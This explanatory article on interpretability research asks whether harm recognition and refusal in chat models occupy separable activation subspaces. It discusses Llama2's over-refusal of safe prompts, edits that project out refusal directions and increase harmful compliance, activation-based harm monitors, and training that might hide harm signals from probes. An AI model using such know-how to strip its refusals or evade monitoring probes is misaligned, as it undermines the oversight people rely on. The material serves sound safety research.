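# Can harm recognition be separated from refusal by projecting subspaces out of a language model's activations?

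## Harm recognition, refusal and capability, and what separating them would mean

Developers train chat models, which are language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, to follow instructions but decline some of them. To decline in the right places, a model has to recognize that a request is harmful and refuse on that basis. Its capability, meaning its ability to carry out the request, is a third component. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, want to know whether harm recognition, refusal and capability occupy separate parts of a model's internal state, so that someone could remove one and leave the others intact.

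Suppose a user asks "How do I kill a person?", "How do I kill a Python process?" or "What is 17 times 24?" (Killing a Python process means stopping a running program.) A good assistant declines the first and answers the other two. The contrast between killing a person and killing a process comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. The arithmetic question is harmless, and a wrong answer to it is a failure of ability. By design, XSTest does not score ability. It counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so a model that gave the wrong command for stopping the process would still pass.

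Declining the Python question is over-refusal, which has two possible causes. The word "kill" may have led the model to class the request as harmful, or the model may have classed it as harmless and declined anyway. Röttger and colleagues mostly attribute over-refusal to the first cause, which they call lexical overfitting (too much sensitivity to particular words), but some of their examples look more like the second. Meta's Llama2 model, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 24 of 25 prompts that placed violent wording in an explicitly safe context. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life". The reply mentions the game, so information about the safe context was present somewhere in the model.

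The same ambiguity arises when a model answers a harmful request. Either it failed to recognize the harm, or it recognized the harm and answered anyway. These failures need different fixes, but Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that they "cannot be distinguished from output behaviour alone". More generally, two models can compute identical outputs in radically different ways, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Telling the two failures apart therefore requires examining the model's internal state. "Harm recognition" is shorthand for any internal difference between harmful and harmless requests, whatever the model then does, and implies nothing about awareness.

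### Activations, positions and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current chat models, the running list is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. A layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back:

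new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, where *d* ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A direction is a single axis in that space, at any angle to the original coordinates, and a subspace is the space that one or more such axes span. Elhage and colleagues note that the stream can carry many pieces of information at once, because a layer can write each one into its own subspace for particular later layers to read. Harm recognition and refusal might therefore sit in different subspaces. If they did, one could project out one of them by removing the part of each activation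 that lies in its subspace and keeping the rest.

All this assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It has well-documented counterexamples, including representations that run along curves.

The choice of token position for measuring activations also matters. Software wraps each request to a chat model in a chat template, a fixed set of formatting tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Researchers often use two positions. The instruction token is the last token of the user's request, and the template token is the last formatting token before the reply. Attention lets each position draw on everything before it, so the whole request is available at both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao,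 Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two and associates the instruction token with harmfulness and the template token with refusal. The division is probably not that clean, and the position alone does not establish what a measurement represents. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless text are most separable at the template tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, in Llama, Mistral, Gemma and several other model families.

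The usual measuring instrument is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and predicts a property from it, such as "harmful" or "harmless". A simple way to get the weights is the difference of means. One averages the activations over harmful prompts, averages them again over harmless prompts, and subtracts:

direction = (mean over harmful prompts) − (mean over harmless prompts)

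*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses this method instead of logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier, on the grounds that the resulting direction has more causal influence on the model's output. The subtraction can produce a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction, depending on which prompts are averaged and which token position the activations come from. The two are easy to confuse because the harmful prompts in an ordinary set are also the ones the model declines, so the difference between the averages reflects both harmfulness and refusal.

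A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Activations can contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later layer uses.

The evidence repeatedly uses two measures, cosine similarity and AUROC. Cosine similarity compares two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. AUROC measures how well a score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

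A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful prompts when its false-alarm rate is kept low. Llorente-Saguer measured an AUROC of 0.939 for ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter model built to classify unsafe text. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, it caught about 30% of the harmful ones.

### Four senses of "separable"

Papers that call harm recognition and refusal "separate" can mean quite different things by it. Four senses cover most of the evidence.

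1. Geometric: the two directions are nearly orthogonal.
2. Informational: after an edit has erased one concept, a newly trained probe can still read the other. "Erased" means that no linear predictor of the first concept does better than a constant guess.
3. Causal: changing one leaves the behaviour that belongs to the other as it was. If an edit suppresses refusal, for example, the model still gives the right answer when someone asks whether a request could cause harm.
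4. Selective: the edit does not hurt performance on unrelated tasks such as mathematics or general knowledge.

Harm recognition and refusal can be causally separable in one direction but not the other. If a model refuses because it has recognized harm, then changing its harm recognition should also change its refusals, but changing its refusals could leave harm recognition intact. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes this order in a multilingual model, where the harm signal appears in the middle layers and the large change that accompanies refusal comes late. A claim of causal separation therefore has to state which of the two the experimenters changed.

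Geometric separation is the easiest kind to measure and probably the weakest evidence. Zhao and colleagues give a cosine similarity of around 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama2, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* finds no value above 0.10 in any layer. Low values are normal in a space this large. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the smallest Llama2 model, typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. Near-orthogonality therefore shows little more than that the two directions are not the same axis.

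Two directions being at right angles does not imply that they carry different information. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this with points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. The coordinate axes are at right angles, yet the coordinates depend on each other, because a value close to 1 on one axis forces the others close to 0. Something similar happens in real models. Llorente-Saguer fitted two directions to the same four chat models, one from the strongest activations across the prompt's tokens and one from the final template token. The directions were about 73° apart, and each still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.9 when applied to the other's activations.

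Two orthogonal directions can still be causally linked. Projecting out one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers are nonlinear and can mix the two. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested pairs of orthogonal directions that both influence refusal, and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

Removing information from a layer and changing the model's behaviour are also separate effects. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example, a layer that stores the same yes-or-no fact in two coordinates. After the first is deleted, a new probe can still read the fact from the second, but the model's behaviour collapses if its later layers relied on the first. Conversely, an edit may erase a harm signal that no later layer uses, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. An unchanged output is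 therefore weak evidence that an edit left the information intact.

An edit can separate harm recognition from refusal without being selective, because it may also damage other abilities, such as arithmetic. Some damage is to be expected under the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues regard as plausible but unproven for large models. It holds that networks represent far more features than they have dimensions, so the features cannot all be orthogonal, and deleting any one direction removes a little of many others. A good score on a mathematics benchmark after an edit is not evidence that harm recognition and refusal are separate, since the benchmark depends on neither. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones and general capability separately, which is the minimum needed to test whether an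 edit is selective.

### Why the answer matters

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the most everyday reason to separate harm recognition from refusal. In the 2023 tests by Röttger and colleagues, Llama2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. If refusal of harmless requests had its own direction, a developer could reduce it without affecting refusals of harmful ones. Wang and colleagues computed a candidate direction as the difference of means between harmless prompts that sound harmful and ordinary harmless prompts. Removing it also made the model comply with many more harmful requests. The two kinds of refusal overlapped, and the direction was useful for reducing over-refusal only after the researchers removed the shared part.

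A second use is monitoring. A monitor that detects the model's own refusal misses the most important cases, in which the model fails to refuse a harmful prompt. One that detects harm recognition could still catch these, provided its signal does not depend on refusal. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, and report that it performs as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, across several kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). Llorente-Saguer found that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, Latent Guard caught 58% of harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 caught 93%. This second comparison used direct requests with no jailbreaks, so both results may be right, but they do not support a general claim that internal monitors are better.

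A monitor also has to keep working after the model is trained further. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models penalised during training according to a harmfulness probe, which might have hidden the signal from probes. A new probe fitted to one of the changed models still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in an otherwise benign reply.

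The last reason concerns how much protection safety training gives. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal harm judgement. This suggests that the fragile part is the connection from recognition to refusal, and a model's refusal rate is a poor measure of how easily that connection breaks. Separation therefore helps whoever builds the monitor but is a problem for whoever relies on the refusals. The problem would be worse if refusal also turned out to be separate from capability, because a model could then lose its refusals without becoming less useful. *HARC* (2026) accepts that harmfulness and refusal are separable in current models and treats this as a defect. It proposes a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together, so that a model that registers harm is harder to manipulate into complying.

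## How a concept is projected out of activations

Concept erasure means editing activations so that a predictor can no longer recover a chosen attribute from them. Most of the methods come from research on gender bias, where a typical task is to remove a person's gender from the vector that encodes their biography while keeping their profession. Removing harm from a chat model's activations while keeping refusal is much the same problem. Both are difficult because the attribute to remove and the attribute to keep tend to occur together.

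A two-dimensional example helps in comparing the methods. Suppose that a model's activations consist of two numbers and carry only two facts:

x = h·u + r·v, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8)

Here h is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and r is 1 if the model will refuse and −1 if it will answer. Half the prompts are harmful, and the model refuses half of all prompts. Both directions have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6, so they are far from orthogonal. We first assume that h and r are independent, so the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often. No useful chat model behaves this way, but the assumption isolates the effect of the angle between the directions.

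### Removing one direction

The simplest edit is an orthogonal projection. For a direction a of length 1,

x' = x − a(a·x)

The dot product a·x measures how far the activation x extends along a, and the edit subtracts that component. This moves each activation to the nearest point that has no component along a. The formula guarantees nothing about other directions, so whether the edit removes the concept depends on the choice of a.

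The difference of means is a good choice. In the example, refusals cancel out within each class, so harmful prompts average to u and harmless ones to −u. The difference of means therefore points along u, and removing u deletes h completely. Removing u also turns v into (0, 0.8), which is 0.8 times as long as v. Refusal is still there, but a later layer that measured it along v would receive only 64% of the original signal.

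### INLP and RLACE

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older approach that takes the directions from trained classifiers. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the activations onto the classifier's nullspace (the vectors its weights score as zero), and trains a new classifier on the result. It repeats these steps until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. The directions are orthogonal to one another, so all the rounds together amount to a single projection. For a yes-no concept, each round removes one dimension.

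The method needs many rounds. On GloVe word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers, a linear classifier initially distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy, which fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues also compared ten learned directions with ten hand-picked ones, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Removing the learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the hand-picked ones lowered it only to 80.7%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions.

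The two-dimensional example suggests a different reason why INLP needs many rounds. The best linear classifier for harm has weights proportional to (0.8, −0.6), because that direction is orthogonal to v and so refusal does not affect the classifier's output. Projecting this direction out leaves v unchanged but turns u into 0.6v, so the activations become (r + 0.6h)·v. A threshold along v can still predict harm with 75% accuracy. Another round projects out v, which removes refusal as well. INLP fails here because the direction that best predicts a concept is usually not the direction along which the concept moves the activations.

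Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved a version of this for linear regression. If X holds the activations and y the labels, INLP starts by removing the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The single direction whose removal leaves a linear regression with nothing to use is the covariance, Xᵀy. Their alternative, RLACE, sets up a game between a predictor and a projection:

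minimize over θ, maximize over P: the total loss of predicting y from θ·(Px)

The projection is found through a game between two players. The predictor θ is optimized to recover the concept as well as possible, while P, an orthogonal projection that may remove only k dimensions, is optimized to make that as hard as possible. For regression, removing the covariance solves the game exactly. Classification has no exact solution, so RLACE relaxes the set of allowed projections to a convex one and alternates small steps for the two players, which only approximates the optimum.

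In practice it comes close. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues took biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model, and tried to remove gender while keeping profession:

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| RLACE, 1 dimension | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.2% | 71.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender scores 53.5%. Removing one dimension was therefore enough, and the other 99 that INLP removed lowered accuracy on profession by about seven points. The number of rounds INLP takes doesn't measure how many dimensions a concept occupies.

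*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reports that projecting out the difference of means once removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the similarities between unrelated words less. INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations. But most of its effects came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so it is doubtful that the later rounds were removing subtler traces of it.

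### Why equal class means are enough

A single projection along the difference of means works because of a theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which states that activations are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean. Linear guardedness is the formal version of "erased". It means that no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss function, including those normally used to train probes.

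Suppose first that all the classes have the same mean activation. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that a predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, which is the same for every class here. The predictor therefore does no better than one that always makes that prediction.

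If the class means differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant predictor shifts its scores toward the correct classes on average. This lowers the average cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, so the constant predictor was not optimal and the activations were not guarded.

The class means are equal exactly when the activations have zero covariance with the concept label, because a coordinate's covariance with membership of a class is the probability of the class times the gap between the class mean and the overall mean. So an edit of the form r(x) = Ax + b guards the concept if and only if AΣ_xz = 0, where Σ_xz is the covariance between the activations x and the concept label z.

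For a yes-no concept, Σ_xz points along the difference of means. An orthogonal projection that removes only one dimension must remove this direction to guard the concept. RLACE with k = 1 would therefore remove the difference-of-means direction if it reached its optimum.

### LEACE, the smallest edit that works

Linear guardedness leaves a lot of freedom. Setting every activation to zero would achieve it. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the guarding edit that changes the activations least on average:

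r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P (Σ^(1/2))⁺ (x − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the activations, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of (Σ^(1/2))⁺ Σ_xz.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. It first subtracts the mean, then whitens the data, rescaling it to vary equally in all directions. P picks out the part that correlates with the concept. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening, and subtracting the result from x removes only that part.

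LEACE is the smallest guarding edit of this form under every measure of length that comes from an inner product, including the usual Euclidean one. To show this, we can treat each coordinate of the activation as a random variable and measure the distance between two variables by their mean squared difference. Centred variables are then at right angles when they are uncorrelated, so projecting a coordinate orthogonally onto the variables uncorrelated with the concept gives the closest substitute among them. After whitening, this substitute can be found with an ordinary orthogonal projection. The result holds for all these measures of length because the argument applies to each coordinate separately and in any coordinate system.

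For a yes-no concept, LEACE's formula reduces to two vectors, the regression weights and the difference of means. LEACE uses the weights, which point in the direction INLP would delete first, to estimate the concept, and then subtracts that estimate along the difference of means. In the example, the weights (1, −0.75) recover h exactly, and the subtraction runs along u. The result is r·v, which has no harm component and keeps the full refusal component.

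The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 1.36 for the orthogonal removal of u. Orthogonal removal moves each point to the nearest place on the line perpendicular to u. LEACE can change the points less on average because guardedness determines only what the edit removes, not the line the points land on. It uses an oblique projection, which here moves the points onto the line along v.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that projecting out the difference of means is equivalent to LEACE when the activations are white, meaning that they have a mean of zero and a covariance matrix equal to the identity. When unrelated features correlate with the chosen direction, orthogonal projection also removes part of them.

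Erasing a concept from a language model can do a lot of collateral damage. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several models, fitting the edits one layer at a time because each erasure changes the input to later layers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An experimenter who used only the orthogonal method would have badly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. In a related test on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left the information partly readable.

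Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen vectors, and in some of these models the activations grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending in some of the orthogonal projection. This keeps the guarantee because any mixture of two edits that satisfy it also satisfies it.

A more basic limit of all these methods is that they target only information a linear classifier can find. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy, and after RLACE, similar nonlinear classifiers scored above 90%. A transformer's later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe cannot find.

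*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that makes the whole distributions of the classes match. Because this matching does not enforce equal means, the procedure first runs a version of LEACE to guarantee linear erasure. Removing more dimensions erases more of the concept but preserves less of everything else. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without destroying the representation, since a network could in principle store a fact in encrypted form.

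### Projecting to zero or to a mean

The formula x' = x − a(a·x) sets the component along a to zero, which makes sense as "removal" only if zero means that the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that it usually does not. Typical activations lie far from the origin, and the typical level of most behaviours in a network is not "none". Their affine correction projects to a reference point x₀ instead:

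x' = x − a(a·x) + a(a·x₀)

A natural choice for x₀ is the mean activation over prompts that do not trigger the behaviour. Suppose every activation in the two-dimensional example had an extra 5 along u, so that harmful prompts averaged 6 on that axis and harmless ones 4. Plain projection would set each activation's component along u to 0, well away from either average, while the affine version, with harmless prompts as the reference, would set it to 4.

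A linear probe trained after the edit performs equally well with plain or affine projection, because the two results differ only by a constant that the probe's constant term absorbs. The model's later layers are fixed, so the same difference can change their output drastically. In one recurrent language model, Marshall and colleagues found that plain projection of a refusal direction reduced the output to nonsense, while the affine version left it coherent. Broken output after plain projection is therefore poor evidence that refusal shares its direction with general language ability, since the edit may have moved the activations outside the range where the network works properly.

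LEACE includes a correction of this kind. It operates on x − μ, which leaves the average activation unchanged, although μ is the mean over all prompts rather than the mean of one class.

### When harm and refusal go together

So far harm and refusal have been independent, and a cosine of 0.6 did little damage. Now take the same u and v, but let the model refuse every harmful prompt and answer every harmless one. This is closer to the ordinary data from which researchers compute these directions. The difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts now points along u + v = (1.6, 0.8). Removing that direction sends u to (0.2, −0.4) and v to (−0.2, 0.4), which are exact opposites. The four possible cases end up as follows:

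| Prompt and response | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, refused | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless, answered | (−1.6, −0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Harmful, answered | (0.4, −0.8) | (0.4, −0.8) |
| Harmless, refused | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0.8) |

The edit erases harm perfectly on the data used to fit it, mapping harmful and harmless prompts to the same point, but it also erases refusal on that data. If the model later complies with a jailbreak or refuses a harmless prompt, the edit leaves the activation unchanged. The edit removes what harm and refusal have in common and keeps the difference between them, so it removes neither concept.

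LEACE cannot help here because the fitting data vary only along u + v, and for such data LEACE makes the same edit as orthogonal projection. Making the two directions orthogonal would not help either. With v = (0, 1), the contrast is (1, 1), and removing it sends u to (0.5, −0.5) and v to (−0.5, 0.5). These sum to zero, so the matched cases still merge.

Correlation in the data can therefore entangle two concepts far more than the angle between their directions does. To measure this, Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, define the interference of one concept with another as the share of the second concept's recoverability lost when LEACE erases the first. If recoverability is the proportion of variance that a linear predictor explains, interference in the two-dimensional example equals the square of the correlation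 between h and r, whatever the angle between u and v. It is 0 when h and r are independent and 1 when they always match.

That last result depends on the example having no noise. With noise, the angle would also matter, because shortening v makes refusal harder to detect. Still, a low cosine between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction does little to predict an edit's effect without knowing how often harm and refusal coincided in the fitting data.

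Including harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses would weaken the correlation between harm and refusal in the data. For this reason, Wang and colleagues use harmless prompts that sound harmful to derive their false-refusal vector. Such prompts are scarcer than ordinary ones, so in practice harm and refusal will stay correlated to some degree.

### Preserving a second variable

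If the attribute worth keeping is known in advance, the edit can protect it explicitly. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method known as SPLINCE, which adds a second condition to LEACE. Let z be the label to erase and y the label to keep. SPLINCE is the smallest edit r(x) = Ax + b that satisfies both

A Σ_xz = 0 and A Σ_xy = Σ_xy

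The condition on z guarantees linear guardedness. The condition on y keeps the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. The solution again whitens the activations, applies an oblique projection, and then unwhitens them. It exists as long as the two sets of covariance directions do not overlap after whitening. In the example where harm and refusal always match, Σ_xz and Σ_xy are the same vector. SPLINCE has no solution there because no edit can both delete and keep that vector.

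Holstege and colleagues also show that SPLINCE reduces to LEACE, making the extra condition redundant, when the covariance directions of z and y are orthogonal after whitening. Orthogonality before whitening is neither sufficient nor necessary. In the independent version of the example, u and v have a cosine of 0.6, but whitening makes them orthogonal, so LEACE already leaves refusal untouched.

For a yes-no concept, mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all delete the same direction and differ only in where they map the rest of the activation. A second theorem in the same paper shows that a linear model trained on the edited activations without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions whichever method is used. In the independent example, orthogonal projection shortened refusal to 0.8 of its length, but a new probe would compensate with larger weights. The choice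 of method still matters for the later layers of a chat model, because their weights are fixed. A new probe can therefore recover refusal perfectly even when those layers receive a weakened version of it.

### Leakage within groups

Linear guardedness describes averages over a whole dataset. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues warned in 2020 that a set of biographies could be guarded for gender as a whole while gender remained readable within one profession, for example among the nurses. To reduce the problem, they trained each round's classifier on the members of a single profession.

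He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that erasers that work on the whole population cannot avoid this problem. If the attribute to erase is associated with the task label, and the edited activations keep any linear signal about the task, then the attribute cannot be hidden from linear classifiers both overall and within each task group. The remaining information is called conditional leakage.

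The proof rests on splitting a covariance into two parts. With harm as the attribute, refusal as the task, and both labels coded 0 or 1,

covariance of x with harm = average covariance within the refused and answered groups + (mean of x when refused − mean of x when answered) × covariance of harm with refusal

Erasing harm across the whole dataset makes the total covariance between the activations and the harm label zero. This total is the average covariance within the refused and answered groups plus the covariance between the group means. If harm and refusal are associated and the activations still distinguish refusing from answering on average, the covariance between the group means is not zero. The average covariance within the groups must then cancel it, so harm stays linearly readable in at least one group.

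In the two-dimensional example, suppose harm and refusal match in 90% of prompts, which gives a correlation of 0.8. LEACE then leaves (r − 0.8h)·v, a single coordinate along v. SPLINCE leaves the same coordinate, but stretched and pointed along 0.8u + v. He and colleagues propose a different target, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes only the differences between harmful and harmless prompts within each group. In the example, it leaves r·(0.8u + v).

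| Prompt and response | Share of prompts | After LEACE | After SPLINCE | After TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, refused | 45% | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Harmless, refused | 5% | 1.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful, answered | 5% | −1.8 | −5 | −1 |
| Harmless, answered | 45% | −0.2 | −0.56 | −1 |

After LEACE, harmful and harmless prompts both average exactly 0, so a probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But among the refused prompts, harmful ones sit at 0.2 and harmless ones at 1.8, so anyone who knows that the model refused can tell them apart perfectly. LEACE also shrinks the refusal signal in the typical cases from 1 to 0.2. SPLINCE restores the covariance with refusal only by scaling everything up, including the gap between harmful and harmless refused prompts.

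Even for the dataset as a whole, LEACE's guarantee covers only average convex loss. It does not cover accuracy or AUROC for a threshold chosen other than by minimizing that loss. After LEACE, labeling prompts above zero harmful and the rest harmless is right 90% of the time. The theorem allows this because the rare prompts at 1.8 and −1.8 count heavily in the average loss.

After TC-LEACE, harmful and harmless prompts can't be separated within either group. Refusal still predicts harm 90% of the time, because the edit is designed to preserve that association. It therefore provides guardedness within each group but not over the whole dataset.

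He and colleagues measured the effect on chest X-rays encoded by an image model. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, or chance, on the data used to fit the edit. On new images, classifiers that were also given the diagnosis detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771 within diagnosis groups. Logistic regression alone reached 0.606, so much of the remaining signal was nonlinear. LEACE also lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. TC-LEACE brought it back to 0.865 with about the same leakage within groups (0.767), so most of the damage LEACE did to the task had not made the tube harder to detect.

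Some of the linear leakage came from estimating the edit on limited data, since LEACE's guarantee covers only the sample used to fit it. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same images they attacked, logistic regression still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups, against 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The linear leak that the theorem predicts therefore does occur in this dataset, but it is modest. TC-LEACE's advantage also depends on a strong association. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly associated, its benefit to the task was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

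The theorem applies to any vectors, including a chat model's activations, although the effect sizes found in images may not carry over. In a model that refuses reliably, harm and refusal are almost perfectly correlated. If someone erases harm from such a model's activations across all prompts and a linear probe can still detect refusal, some harm information must remain within the refused prompts, the answered prompts, or both.

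## How to tell whether an erasure worked

The guarantees of linear erasure cover only one layer, one dataset and one kind of predictor, so they don't establish that an edit removed a concept from a working model. Removing one direction often leaves the concept in place, but researchers commonly assume it is gone when they interpret the model's behaviour afterwards. If performance drops sharply, they conclude that the model needed the concept, and if nothing changes, that it didn't.

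In Jiang's example, the activations store a fact y twice, as h = (y, y). Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe trained on the edited activations still recovers y from the second. The model's behaviour may collapse or stay the same, depending on which coordinate its later layers use, so neither outcome shows whether the model could function without y.

The problem in this example is the choice of direction. The difference of means points along (1, 1), and projecting out that direction sends every activation to (0, 0). Removing one direction can therefore be enough to erase a yes-no concept. The experimenter can't tell from the model's behaviour whether they removed the right one, but they can tell by refitting a probe, at least for linear information.

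### Refitting the probe

Jiang ran this check on networks that track a running state as they read a sequence. The three tasks were to track parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd), the running product of a series of permutations, and the nesting depth of brackets. Most of the networks were small four-layer models spanning five architectures, including the transformer and Mamba, which carries a state forward instead of using attention. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M.

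Projecting out the probe's direction removed almost no information. In a transformer trained on bracket depth, probe accuracy was 1.000 before the edit and 1.000 after the probe was refitted. In a Mamba network trained on parity, the two accuracies were 0.987 and 0.988. Probe accuracy changed by at most 0.02 in 58 of 60 small networks. The effect on behaviour varied much more. The edit reduced the transformer's task accuracy on bracket depth by nearly a third, but reduced the networks' accuracy on parity and permutations by only 0 to 4.9%. The usual interpretation would be that the networks relied on the bracket count but did not use the other two quantities.

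Jiang then used INLP to remove directions until a refitted probe performed at chance or the maximum number of directions had been removed. This reversed the conclusion for parity and permutations. On a scale where 0 is the unedited model's accuracy and 1 is chance, the small networks lost between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces of equal size caused losses of at most 0.039. On parity, the pretrained models Pythia and Mamba lost 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces. Removing only the probe's single direction from the same Mamba model had caused a loss of 0.02%.

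The results for pretrained models are less consistent than those averages suggest. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance within the limit of 256 directions, and the losses varied widely between training runs. On bracket depth, Pythia lost 0.92 after the targeted erasure but also 0.42 after a random one, because 256 directions make up a third of the layer. By contrast, after Jiang removed 23 directions from one small Mamba network, a refitted probe for parity scored 0.514, about chance, yet the network still solved the task perfectly well. Linear erasure had succeeded at that one layer without removing anything the network needed for the task.

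None of these tasks involves harm or refusal, so the method carries over to chat models but the numbers do not. Jiang's directions came from logistic regression, whereas researchers often compute harmfulness and refusal directions as differences of means. After such a difference-of-means direction is projected out, a linear probe refitted at the same layer on the same prompts should fall to chance by construction, so the informative refits are on new prompts and at later layers.

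A model can also rely heavily on a concept yet barely change when one component that carries it is removed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examined how AION-1 estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance. In the first layer, one of the twelve attention heads (units that move information between positions in parallel) encoded the galaxy's spatial extent best. Switching off that head changed the R² of the redshift estimates, the share of variance they explain, by less than 0.002. But replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered R² from 0.931 to 0.556, so the model does rely on spatial extent. A probe refitted on the other eleven heads did as well as a probe on the best head alone, which shows that they carried spatial extent too.

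Later layers can also mask the effect of a removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which an early component adds x to the score of an output and a later component subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the early component also removes that response, so the score changes by only 0.3x, even though the early component directly contributed x.

### Random subspaces as a control

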